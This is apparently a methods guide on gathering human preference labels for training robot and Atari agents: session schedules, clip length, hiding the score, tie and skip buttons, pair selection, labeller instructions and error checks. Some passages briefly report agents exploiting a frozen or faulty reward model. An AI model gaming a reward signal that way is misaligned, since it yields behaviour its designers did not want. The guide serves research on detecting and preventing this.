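| Experiment | Teacher | Total queries | Queries per session (M) | Steps between sessions (K) | Approximate number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two-legged walking | Scripted | 1,400 | 140 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues, four-legged walking | Scripted | 1,400 | 70 | 20,000 | 20 |
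| Lee and colleagues, hardest robot-arm tasks | Scripted | 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 | 391 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a window | Scripted | 200 | 8 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a window | Human | 64 | 8 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a door | Human | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, reaching a target | Human | 48 | 8 | 20,000 | 6 |

Nobody could reasonably attend 391 sessions, so a schedule that works with a scripted teacher may need a complete redesign for human labellers. The human experiments in the table used six to ten sessions of eight or ten queries each.

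Hejna and Sadigh doubled the gap between labelling sessions when a person took over the window task. They had seen people make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, and hoped that longer training between sessions would produce more clips of the behaviour the reward model currently scored highly. Suppose a few wrong answers have led the reward model to score pushing the window frame as highly as closing the window. After 5,000 steps the agent may still be moving too erratically for anyone to notice, but after 10,000 it may be pushing the frame steadily, and the labeller can mark that down. Hejna and Sadigh also let people skip queries and chose more pairs at random, and they didn't test the longer gap separately, so its benefit alone is unknown.

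A longer gap between labelling sessions also means the agent trains for longer on a faulty reward model. The best spacing therefore depends on how quickly the agent's behaviour changes, which a few scripted runs can show. Sessions are too close together if clips from two successive sessions look the same, and too far apart if the agent has already developed a strange new habit by the next session.

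Session size may matter less than the total number of labels, at least when the reward model starts with some knowledge. In another scripted experiment, Hejna and Sadigh trained a simulated cheetah to run at a set speed, with a session every 5,000 steps. Whether sessions had 3, 5 or 10 queries, their method had learned the task after about 100 queries, which took roughly 33 sessions at the smallest size and 10 at the largest. PEBBLE, which had no pretrained reward model, performed far worse even with 1,000 queries, so the finding about session size may not apply to it.

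With 8 queries every 10,000 steps, a budget of 64 runs out by about step 80,000. Hejna and Sadigh's agents kept training after that, with no new labels to correct the reward model. In the same situation, Ibarz and colleagues' agents found behaviour that a frozen reward model wrongly scored highly. It would be safer to hold back one session until near the end of training, or at least to have somebody watch a few late clips.

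Sessions of equal size can approximate the falling label rate if the gaps between them grow. Ten sessions of 500 would spread the 5,000 later Atari labels over a 50-million-frame run if they started at about 0, 1.4, 3.1, 5.3, 8.0, 11.6, 16.1, 21.8, 29.1 and 38.3 million frames. These are the points at which the formula for the number of labels by frame T gives 0, 500, 1,000 and so on. Nearly 12 million frames without labels follow the last session, so it may be worth moving some of its queries later.

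At the other extreme, the software can update its estimate of the reward after every answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this in a study of 12 people who compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying coffee. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features, such as the distance to a laptop and how upright the cup was. After each answer, the software re-estimated the weights and used them to choose the next pair from a library of ready-made movements. No agent trained between answers, so no policy could change during labelling. The study tested better starting estimates and explanations of what the robot was unsure about. It didn't compare updating after every answer with updating after every ten, so its results don't measure how much the immediate updates helped.

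The same idea could be useful inside a pause-and-wait session. PEBBLE chooses all M queries with the same reward model, so several may be nearly the same. The software could instead refit the reward model after every few answers and use it to choose the next pairs, keeping the policy frozen until the session ends. Labellers would have to wait for each refit, briefly for a small network, but the waits could become tedious with a large one.

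### Software

Three published tools cover different parts of the work. *imitation* (2022) is a library with seven algorithms for learning rewards or imitating behaviour. Users can replace the reward network or the reinforcement-learning algorithm without rewriting the rest, so it is useful for building baselines.

Yuan and colleagues' Uni-RLHF includes a web interface for labellers. In online mode, it regularly takes clips from the agent's stored experience and shows them to people while the agent and reward model train asynchronously. Several people can label at once because their answers go into a shared database. However, its ready-made learning methods are for labels collected beforehand, so an online experiment needs more setting up.

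RLHF-Blender can also train an agent during a labelling session. Metz and colleagues warn that this may need careful synchronisation or tuning. They prefer recorded behaviour, ideally from agents of different skill levels.

These descriptions date from 2022 to 2024, and research software changes or stops working as the packages it depends on are updated. Before choosing a tool, an experimenter should run the current version from start to finish with a scripted teacher to check that training stops for a session, that the tool can follow the planned label rate, and that a run can restart after a crash without losing labels. For a small experiment, it may be easier to copy Cheng and colleagues' arrangement, which needs little more than a program that saves clips and waits for answers.

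### Choosing a schedule

No experiment described here compares the two schedules with everything else held equal. Lee and colleagues showed that PEBBLE learned more from fewer labels than the 2017 method, but they had rebuilt that method with a newer learning algorithm and also collected its labels in sessions, with 45 or 70 queries per session on the walking and running tasks. Their result supports PEBBLE's exploration and its reuse of old experience, but it is not evidence about whether training should stop while people label.

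The best argument for pausing training is that it gives the experimenter more control. Every run receives the same number of labels at the same points in training, however fast the labeller works. A late labeller delays the experiment but doesn't leave the agent training for longer on an old reward model. The experimenter can also check a batch for careless answers before the reward model learns from them. The drawbacks are that somebody must be available whenever training stops, and the reward can change abruptly after a labelling session.

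In small experiments, the cost of leaving the computer idle is a weak reason not to pause training for labelling. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the machine for an Atari run cost about $25 for a day, or roughly $1 an hour. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, or roughly $7 an hour, so an hour's pause cost much less than an hour of labelling. The comparison would be different for a model that trains on hundreds of expensive processors.

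Asynchronous labelling suits short runs like the backflip, and long runs with enough people to keep answers coming. New labels take effect quickly, so people can correct bad behaviour before the agent has spent thousands of steps on it. Pause-and-wait labelling is better for comparing two methods, even if each run takes longer, because with asynchronous labelling, differences in the labellers' pace can be mistaken for differences between the methods.

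## Making the clips and asking the question

Under any schedule, experimenters must decide how long each clip lasts, what it shows, which answers the labeller can give, and which two clips to compare. Poor choices waste labels, because the reward model learns little from them, and some let the agent learn from information that never came from a person.

### How long a clip should last

Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip, so very short clips save less time than their length suggests. For longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range, which were 1.5 seconds long on the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the robot) and 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps).

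Longer clips were much more useful per clip but less useful per frame. A label only shows which clip's total reward should be higher, not which moment decided it, so the effect of a single stumble is harder for the reward model to isolate in a 200-step clip than in a 25-step one. Single frames remove that problem but give people too little information to judge. In tests with scripted labels on the robot tasks, matching the results from clips would have taken far more comparisons of single frames.

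Most later robot studies also show a second or two of movement, but Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) seem to disagree. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, they had people rate stored clips one at a time, six of them on the Hopper. They judged 50-step Hopper clips too short to assess and allowed up to 200 steps, but no more, because much longer clips make reward learning harder. They report no test of one length against another.

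Converting the steps to seconds removes most of the disagreement. In the standard Hopper software, one step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time. At normal speed, 50 steps last 0.4 seconds, which is hardly enough to see a hop, and 200 steps last 1.6 seconds, almost the same as in 2017. It is therefore best to choose clip length in seconds and then convert it to steps for each task. Researchers can settle the length with a short pilot, timing a few people on clips of half a second, one, two and four seconds and looking for the point where judging time starts to rise steadily with length.

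Both clips in a pair should also have the same number of steps. Some of Kharyal and colleagues' clips were shorter because the robot fell, which ended the episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset). Unequal lengths do little harm when people rate single clips, but in a comparison the Bradley–Terry formula adds up the step scores in each clip. If a labeller prefers a 200-step clip to a 50-step one, the reward model can fit that answer without learning anything about hopping. It can raise every step's score by the same amount, which adds four times as much to the longer clip's total.

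### What the picture gives away

When an experiment hides a task's reward function to measure how much an agent can learn from people, the test is fair only if nothing in the picture or the software reveals the reward.

On Atari, the reward model takes the game screen as input, including the score. It could learn to detect the score going up without learning anything about good play. Christiano and colleagues put a black patch over the score in all seven games, and also covered the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The clips shown to labellers need the same patches, because labellers who can see the score may just compare numbers.

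The programmer's rule for ending an episode is easier to overlook, but it partly determines what the agent learns. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends as soon as the robot falls over. If an early reward model has learned almost nothing and gives every step a score of about +1, an agent that falls after 50 steps collects about 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000. The agent therefore learns to balance, even though none of the labels concern balance. If every step scored about −1 instead, the agent would learn to fall over as quickly as possible.

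Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings. For the robots, they changed the hidden reward function to penalise falling, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from the labels. The Atari games still restarted as usual, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended.

They also removed the standard robot tasks' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because people couldn't see them. Two robots can run at the same speed and look much the same while one uses far more force. With the penalty left in, a labeller who called that pair a tie would be marked wrong, and an agent that did what people wanted would lose points for something labellers couldn't judge. If effort matters in the real task, the video has to show it, perhaps with a coloured bar for the force at each joint.

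A picture can also show too little. Christiano and colleagues warned contractors to expect a lot of "can't tell" answers on the Pendulum task, because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. A camera that follows the robot would save those queries. Sometimes the labeller needs to see more than the agent does. In Hejna and Sadigh's Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that the software hides from the agent but shows to the labeller, so the agent can find out where the target is only through the labels. (Captions, file names and visual quirks that reveal the training method also have to go, for the sake of blinding.)

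### Which answers to allow

Contractors in 2017 used the four arrow keys: left and right to pick a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". Some other interfaces force a choice. The options affect the training data as follows:

| Labeller's answer | What the reward model trains on | Effect on the two clips' totals |
|---|---|---|
| One clip is better | 1 for that clip, 0 for the other | Raises the preferred clip's total relative to the other |
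| Tie | A half for each | Brings the totals closer together |
| Can't tell, or skip | Nothing | None |
| Forced guess between clips that look the same | 1 and 0, at random | Pushes the totals apart in a random direction |

When the reward model gives both clips the same total and the labeller can't see a difference either, a tie leaves the model unchanged. A forced guess pushes the model towards the chosen clip, because the loss changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of gap between the totals. On average, such guesses have the same effect as ties, and they cancel out over thousands of queries but may not over 50.

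"Tie" and "can't tell" should be separate buttons. Two fallen pendulums are a real tie, and the reward model should learn that they are equally bad. If one pendulum is out of sight, recording a tie would teach the model that the two behaviours are equally good, even though the labeller couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues note that ties carry significant information as long as they aren't too common. But in games where points are rare, many pairs have no points in either clip, so even a perfect scripted teacher declares many ties.

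Studies don't always treat these answers the same way. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing pairs from stored clips, leaves pairs that look too similar out of reward learning, while LiRE, one of the methods it is compared with, treats them as ties. Anyone comparing two published label counts should check which rule each study used and whether skipped queries counted towards the label budget.

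A labeller who compares two clips can't say that both are terrible. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study could, because they rated each clip on a scale they chose. But they used from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true reward, so the same rating from two people can't be assumed to mean the same thing.

The software should also decide at random which clip goes on the left. Suppose it always puts the newer clip there, and the labeller presses the left key whenever they can't choose between the two. If that happens in 30 pairs out of 100, the newer clip wins all 30 instead of about 15, and the reward model learns to favour recent behaviour. With random placement, the same habit only adds noise, and it is easy to detect if the software records which side each clip was on.

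### Which pairs to ask about

Choosing pairs at random wastes some queries on comparisons that the reward model can already predict. The usual alternative is the disagreement rule from 2017, which favours pairs on which the reward networks' predictions differ. If three networks give the first clip a 95%, 97% and 99% chance of winning, the labeller's answer will probably change them little. If they give it 20%, 50% and 80%, the answer will substantially correct at least one of them.

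Unfortunately, the rule tends to pick pairs of clips with nearly equal total reward. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) give an approximate proof in *S-EPOA*. They assume that each network's estimate of a clip's total reward contains a random error of the same typical size for every clip. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability changes fastest when the gap between the two totals is near zero.

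Suppose three networks' estimates of the gap between two clips are off by −1, 0 and +1. If the true gap is 0, they predict that the first clip will win with a probability of 27%, 50% and 73%. If the true gap is 4, the same errors give 95%, 98% and 99%. The predictions span 46 percentage points when the gap is 0 but only 4 when it is 4, so the software selects the pair with no real difference for the labeller to compare.

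The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Reward networks are often less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour, so their errors vary in size. Two clips can also look very different but earn the same reward. Experiments with people suggest the problem is real, although most of these experiments are small and the researchers often did the labelling themselves.

When Hejna and Sadigh moved from scripted to human labels, they found that many of the pairs chosen by disagreement looked identical to people because they differed only slightly in the position of the robot's joints. In their main human experiment, one expert labelled for four tasks, training two agents per task with their method and two with PEBBLE. On the two robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and agreed with the true reward more often with their method than with PEBBLE.

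Both methods used disagreement to choose some of the pairs, so the selection rule alone can't explain the difference. Hejna and Sadigh think their pretrained reward model led the agent to handle objects sooner, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart. Near the end of the window task, for example, one of their queries showed a closed window against an open one, while a PEBBLE query showed two arm positions that were hard to distinguish.

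They also had four people label the Reacher task, with 48 queries for each agent. Their method performed well despite wrong answers until agreement with the true reward fell below 75%. Four people are too few to establish that threshold precisely, but the result shows why a run of unanswerable queries matters when there are only 48.

Mu and colleagues tested the problem directly in the S-EPOA work by acting as the labellers. They judged 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several differences in true reward, and their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They then compared S-EPOA with three other methods, giving 20 labels in each of three runs per method, and their answers were more accurate on S-EPOA's pairs.

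The CLARIFY experiments add numbers. On a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, the researchers gave 100 labels per run, in three runs per method, and compared CLARIFY with a method called OPRL that selects by disagreement:

| | Disagreement (OPRL) | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the labellers could answer | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Trained agent's average score | 266 | 421 |

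At these rates, 100 queries would produce about 36 correct labels with disagreement and 55 with CLARIFY. The differences in accuracy and final score are much larger than the variation between runs, but the ten-point difference in answerable queries is not. Even with CLARIFY, more than a third of the pairs went unanswered.

### Making queries answerable

The simplest remedy is to let people skip a pair. This keeps guesses out of the data, but people still spend time watching the clips. Hejna and Sadigh combined skipping with random pairs in their robot-arm experiments with people. Random pairs made up half of the queries, including all of those in the first session, when the reward model had no labels from the new task. Hejna and Sadigh lost little by using random pairs. In their scripted tests, choosing pairs by disagreement helped a lot with opening a drawer but made no difference on some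 of the other tasks.

S-EPOA looks for pairs that are both uncertain and visibly different. Before any labelling, the agent teaches itself a range of distinct skills, such as different ways of moving. The software then scores each pair as

score = (1 + difference between the two skills' estimated rewards) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair with the maximum disagreement of 1 but a skill difference of only 0.1 scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A pair with disagreement of 0.6 and a difference of 0.8 scores 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88, so the software asks about that one instead.

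With a scripted teacher that can't distinguish similar performances, this raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 24% to 46% on a running task for a two-legged robot, but only from 36% to 38% on a walking task for a four-legged one. The teacher judged the whole episodes that the clips came from, so some pairs it could distinguish might look alike to a person who sees only a 1.5-second clip of each.

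CLARIFY learns from the skips by training a network to place clips on a kind of map, with pairs that people could tell apart far from each other and pairs they skipped close together. It then favours pairs at distances where people have usually given a clear answer, and applies the disagreement rule to the pairs it keeps.

Picking only the pairs most likely to be distinguishable can make the agent perform worse. When Mu and colleagues changed CLARIFY to do this, the success rate with scripted labels fell from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on sweeping an object into place. They suspect that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another, so the labels covered less of what the agent could do.

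Choosing queries by disagreement also has more merit than the human tests suggest. In tests with a scripted teacher that skipped close pairs, OPRL had the lowest share of answerable queries among four methods on all four tasks checked. Yet it scored 646 on the two-legged walking task, twice the 323 of a basic method with the same kind of reward network, so the answers it did get seem to have been useful.

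A sensible starting point for a new experiment is an even mix of random and disagreement pairs, with a skip button and a running count of skips for each kind of pair. If labellers skip most of the disagreement pairs, the experimenter can raise the share of random pairs before trying anything more complicated.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a two-legged robot is learning to walk, and training has paused at step 40,000 for a session of ten queries. The software picks five pairs of clips at random. For the other five, it draws 50 candidate pairs and keeps the five on which its three reward networks disagree most. One of these is query 7, where the networks give clip A an 81%, 46% and 22% chance of being preferred to clip B.

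The software renders both clips from the saved simulation, with the same camera, speed and length, and hides anything that shows the reward. A virtual coin toss puts clip B on the left. The labeller watches both, replays them once and presses the left arrow. The software looks up which clip was on the left and stores a preference for B:

```
query:             run 12, session 3, query 7
clip A:            episode 31, steps 400-449 (training step 30,400)
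clip B:            episode 38, steps 120-169 (training step 37,120)
clip data:         observations and actions for both clips
video:             camera 1, 1.5 seconds, reward display hidden
chosen by:         disagreement; predictions for A 0.81, 0.46, 0.22
left-hand clip:    B
labeller:          L04, instructions version 2
key pressed:       left
label:             A = 0, B = 1
shown, answered:   14:02:11, 14:02:17; one replay
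answered at step:  40,000
first used at:     40,000
```

When the software refits the reward model, the network that gave A an 81% chance needs the largest correction for this label. Its loss on the label is 1.66, compared with 0.62 and 0.25 for the other two networks.

Christiano and colleagues' database needed only the two clips and the label, which are enough to fit a reward model. The other fields help diagnose problems. The selection rule can be used to check whether skips come mainly from disagreement pairs, and the times are needed later to calculate seconds per answer. The observations and actions need to be saved because a reward model that learns from joint positions can't be refitted from a video. Skipped queries should also be recorded in full because, although the reward model never trains on them, a method like CLARIFY can use them to choose better pairs.

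The software should store the key pressed and the side each clip was on separately from the final label, because the conversion to a label is easy to get wrong. If the conversion doesn't account for swapped clips, about half the labels will be reversed, and the run will continue without an error message. It is worth testing this before the first real session by sending one obvious pair through the interface twice, with the better clip on the left and then on the right, to check that the same clip wins both times.

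## Choosing and briefing labellers and checking their answers

In many published experiments, one of the researchers labelled the queries. Researchers know the task, the interface and what the reward model needs, so their labels may be better than anyone else's. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) instead asked ten people from outside their team to compare stored clips of a robot arm pressing a button or opening a door.

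### Who labelled in the main studies

| Study | Who labelled | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, six robot tasks and seven Atari games | Contractors | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Christiano and colleagues, Reacher and Cheetah | One of the authors | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip and two other new behaviours | Authors | 800 to 1,300 per behaviour |
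| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE backflip | Authors | 50 |
| Mu and colleagues, S-EPOA and CLARIFY | Authors | 20 and 100 per run |
| Hejna and Sadigh | One expert, plus three other people on Reacher | 48 to 100 per agent |
| Cheng and colleagues, RIME backflip | Five students from unrelated subjects | 100 per student for each method |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Ten people from outside the team | 50 per person for each task |

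Labels from authors can show that an agent can learn a behaviour from comparisons, which was the point of the 2017 backflip, but they give little idea of how well a newcomer would label. When an author labels clips for two competing methods, the author's skill helps both, but their hope for a particular result may help only one. It is therefore especially important to hide which method made each clip.

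Contractors provide better evidence that ordinary people can label from written instructions. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, however, several contractors could work on the same run, and they suggest that inconsistency between contractors may be one reason human labels did worse than scripted ones on some Atari games. If one contractor cares most about survival and another about points, the reward model has to fit both preferences.

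Cheng and colleagues avoided this by giving each student separate runs. Taranovic and colleagues also trained each agent on one person's labels, but only one agent per person for each method and task. The spread in their results therefore combines differences between people with chance differences between runs. Since the clips were already stored, training several agents on each person's labels would separate the two.

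When these human labels replaced labels from a simulated expert, the success rate of one version of their method fell from 82% to 56% on the button and rose from 65% to 86% on the door. A baseline that simply imitates stored behaviour changed in the same way, falling from 69% to 45% on the button and rising from 48% to 74% on the door. Different clips may therefore explain the changes better than different labellers.

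### How instructions become part of the reward

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. Each task also had its own priorities. For the Hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. For the Ant, "standing upright" came first, and speed to the right mattered only when both robots were upright or neither was.

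A rule like this gives the reward model a number that nobody chose. Suppose a clip scores between 0 and 3 for speed, plus a bonus if the robot is upright. A contractor following the Ant rule prefers an upright robot standing still to a fallen one sliding at full speed. With a bonus of 4, these clips score 4 and 3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the upright robot only a 73% chance of being preferred. For the model to predict the contractor's choice with 95% confidence, the gap has to be about 3, so the bonus has to be about 6, which makes staying upright worth twice as much as running at top speed.

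The Ant's built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped learning less. The good results with human labels on this task are therefore evidence for the value of good instructions as much as human judgement.

Even a small rule in the labellers' instructions can change the reward. On the Reacher task, the instructions rank an arm that stays at a middling distance from the target throughout the clip above one that is near it for part of the clip and far away for the rest. Suppose the first arm stays at 5 cm, and the second spends half its clip at 0 cm and half at 10 cm. Both average 5 cm, so they tie under a reward that subtracts the distance. If the reward subtracts the squared distance instead, the average penalties are 25 and 50, and the steady arm scores higher, as the instructions require.

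Contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. Under the instructions, a clip that showed the agent dying was definitely bad, but contractors could treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began. Without that rule, one contractor might mark down every dead agent while another ignored the deaths.

A pilot session with two or three people should reveal most of the rules missing from the instructions, since they will ask questions or disagree about the same pairs. Papers should include the instructions in full. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether labellers in two studies of the same robot were asked to favour the same behaviour.

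### Training labellers and wording the question

Instructions can also affect whether people judge clips the way the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a grid game in which a delivery van loses a point for an ordinary move, gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

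In the training experiment, ten people learned to choose the path with the higher score so far, which is the summed reward that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. Another ten learned to compare the best final score still possible after each path, which amounts to judging by regret. Both groups practised with feedback. Ten others had no such training and were asked, "Which path do you prefer?" Each person labelled 50 pairs.

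The researchers also trained people on the van game and then had them label a different game, set in space. In another experiment, with nine people per group, they changed only the question. To encourage people to judge by summed reward, they asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage people to judge by regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In an earlier experiment, with about 40 people per group, they showed each path's score or regret beside it.

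The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, first without the change and then with it:

| Change | Matched summed reward | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

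Without any intervention, people's answers matched regret more often than summed reward in all four experiments. Asking about immediate outcomes brought the answers about ten points closer to the usual assumption of summed reward and added no time. Training had a larger effect but roughly doubled the length of the study. Displaying the score changed many answers even though nobody told participants to use it, which is another reason to be cautious about studies like *Residual Reward Models*, in which labellers could see the true reward.

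Answers that fit the assumption better did not always produce a better reward model. When labellers had been trained on the score so far in the same game, reward models fitted to their answers led to good play less often than those fitted to the untrained group's answers. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the summed-reward formula, under which several different rewards can fit the labels equally well.

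The groups were small, and participants could see the whole map, so they could judge how well the van might still do. A clip of a robot rarely lets labellers judge this, so regret may have less influence there. For a robot experiment that uses the summed-reward formula, it still makes sense to ask labellers about what happens in the clip, as the 2017 instructions did.

### Disagreement is not always error

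In RIME, students who knew only that the goal was a backflip gave answers that disagreed with the hand-written reward from 2017 nearly 40% of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate, which assumes that the hand-written reward is right. A student who prefers a clean landing to a faster spin may disagree with that reward and still be a good judge of backflips.

Close pairs also cause disagreement. The formula can give one clip a slightly higher total even if both robots are lying on the floor. Suppose three quarters of the pairs look equal to a student, who guesses on those and disagrees with the formula on 10% of the rest. The overall disagreement is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

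RIME's simulated tests suggest that the students' disagreements were not random errors. A program reversed some of the 1,000 labels at random. The agent's score on a two-legged walking task was 647 with 35% of labels reversed, 498 with 40% and 164 with 45%. Its score on a running task fell from 404 at 35% to 247 at 40%. Cheng and colleagues judged that learning had failed at 45% for walking and 40% for running, even with ten times as many labels. Yet with human labels, RIME learned consecutive backflips from only 100 answers.

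Some arithmetic shows how surprising that would be if the disagreements were random. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced question carries one bit of information. If chance reverses 40% of the answers, each one carries

1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.029 bits

A hundred such answers carry about as much information as three reliable ones, which is probably too little to teach a robot to backflip. More likely, the students had a fairly consistent idea of a good backflip, or most disagreements were on close pairs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the backflip used a different robot and the agent had already explored before anyone labelled its clips.

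### Telling carelessness from opinion

An experimenter can learn more by repeating some queries, planting a few with obvious answers, and giving the same pairs to two people. If each answer is wrong at random with probability e, two answers to the same query agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With an error rate of 10%, a person's two answers agree 82% of the time. With an error rate of 40%, they agree only 52% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The table shows what the checks would find under four simplified explanations of a 40% disagreement with a formula:

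| Explanation | Same person asked twice agrees | Two people agree | Obvious queries answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors on every kind of pair | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| Labellers share a steady preference that differs from the formula | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each labeller has a steady but unrelated preference | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Guessing on the three quarters of pairs that look equal, 10% errors on the rest | 58% | 58% | 90% |

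Real labellers will be a mixture of these. A repeated query should come well after the original, with the clips on opposite sides, so that the labeller can't simply remember which key to press. A small number of repeats gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If 4 out of 20 repeats disagree, the estimate is about 11%, but anything from roughly 4% to 30% is plausible. When the label budget is only 50 queries, pooling the repeats from several labellers makes sense.

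Queries with obvious answers are better for catching people who aren't paying attention. If a check has ten of these queries and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, while a careful person who presses the wrong key on one query in twenty has a 99% chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combined planted queries with a quiz on the rules. The last pair always included one path that hit a sheep and one that didn't. They discarded the data of anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep or who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the quiz. These checks removed 19 of 49 people from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment on question wording.

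In the training experiment, the checks removed 9 of the 19 people in the untrained group but only 1 of the 11 in the group that learned to judge by regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The researchers also chose the quiz's pass mark after looking at the scores, and it would be safer to set it in advance.

In an online experiment, removing labellers afterwards doesn't undo the effect their answers had on the agent, so the quiz and some of the obvious queries should come before the first real session. Later checks can be mixed in with the ordinary queries.

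### Reversed answers can go unnoticed

Asking people to look over their answers may catch few mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked for reasons. On four of those pages, the software secretly showed the rejected response instead and described it as the participant's choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

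Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. Some defended a response they had rejected a moment earlier. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning that the text had changed.

Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Language models classified the explanations, and a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. In their explanations or a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The page showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare it with the other. The experiment suggests that labellers may not catch a software bug that reverses their answers, although clips may be easier or harder to remember than text. It doesn't show that the participants' original choices were careless.

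Checking the reward model's accuracy may not reveal wrong labels either. Wu trained language reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after deliberately reversing some labels. With 10% reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

The effect of wrong labels also depended on which pairs they were on. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on the test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. Guessing on close pairs is less harmful than this because it reverses only about half of them, but a labeller with a consistent bias on those pairs could do more damage than one who guesses.

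### Fatigue and drift

The contractors in 2017 compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, so fatigue is a reasonable worry. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In their experiment with two games, people trained to judge by regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, against 1.2 for those trained to judge by the score so far. They also gave a lower rating to their own ability to judge by the measure they had been taught, at 4.6 against 6.0.

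The researchers suspect that fatigue explains why the regret training had no effect in the new game. But each group had only ten people, and even a rating of 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale. The untrained group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The ratings also don't show whether anyone's answers got worse during the session.

Labellers' standards can change even when they aren't tired. Early in a backflip run, a labeller may count any backward lean as progress, while an hour later the same person may care mostly about the landing. Comparing two clips helps somewhat because the labeller judges both by the same standard, but that standard can still change between sessions.

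Drift is hard to spot in an online experiment because the clips change too. People may skip fewer queries or answer faster because the agent has improved. Answer times also depend heavily on the question. In a study of word sentiment, *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated that people need 4.4 seconds to label one word but 17.3 seconds to rank and label four.

Showing the same set of pairs early and late in the run avoids this problem. Suppose a labeller's answers disagree on 18% of repeats within a session, which implies a 10% error rate, but on 30% of repeats between the first session and the last. If the labeller's opinion has reversed on a share d of the pairs, those pairs will disagree 82% of the time and the others 18%:

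0.18 × (1 − d) + 0.82 × d = 0.30

This gives a d of about 19%. The labeller may have learned what a good backflip looks like, which would make the later answers better. In that case, the experimenter can ask some of the early queries again and replace the old labels before refitting the reward model.

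## Hiding which method produced a clip

When one person labels clips for two competing methods, knowing which method made a clip can change how carefully that person works. Both clips in a query usually come from the same agent, so the labeller can't favour a method by choosing its clip. But they might replay their favourite method's clips and think hard about its close pairs, then skip the other method's close pairs or call them ties. The favourite's reward model would then get better training data, even if every answer were honest.

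Simulations give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Cheng and colleagues trained PEBBLE on 500 scripted labels in a two-legged walking task. Its average score was 749 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 490 when 20% were wrong, and the extra errors presumably caused most of that 259-point gap. With 10% wrong labels, RIME scored 909, 160 points more than PEBBLE. A labeller who made twice as many mistakes for one method could therefore create a bigger gap than the real difference between the two methods. These scores are averages over five runs that varied widely, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

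If skipped queries count towards the label budget, a labeller who skips far more of one method's queries can also put that method at a disadvantage, because it gets fewer labels to train on. With 20% of labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 656 when trained on 1,000 labels and 490 when trained on 500.

The bias could also go the other way, because a labeller who is anxious to be fair may take extra care with the rival method's clips. Hiding the method is easier than working out afterwards which method the labeller favoured.

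### Mixing two runs for one labeller

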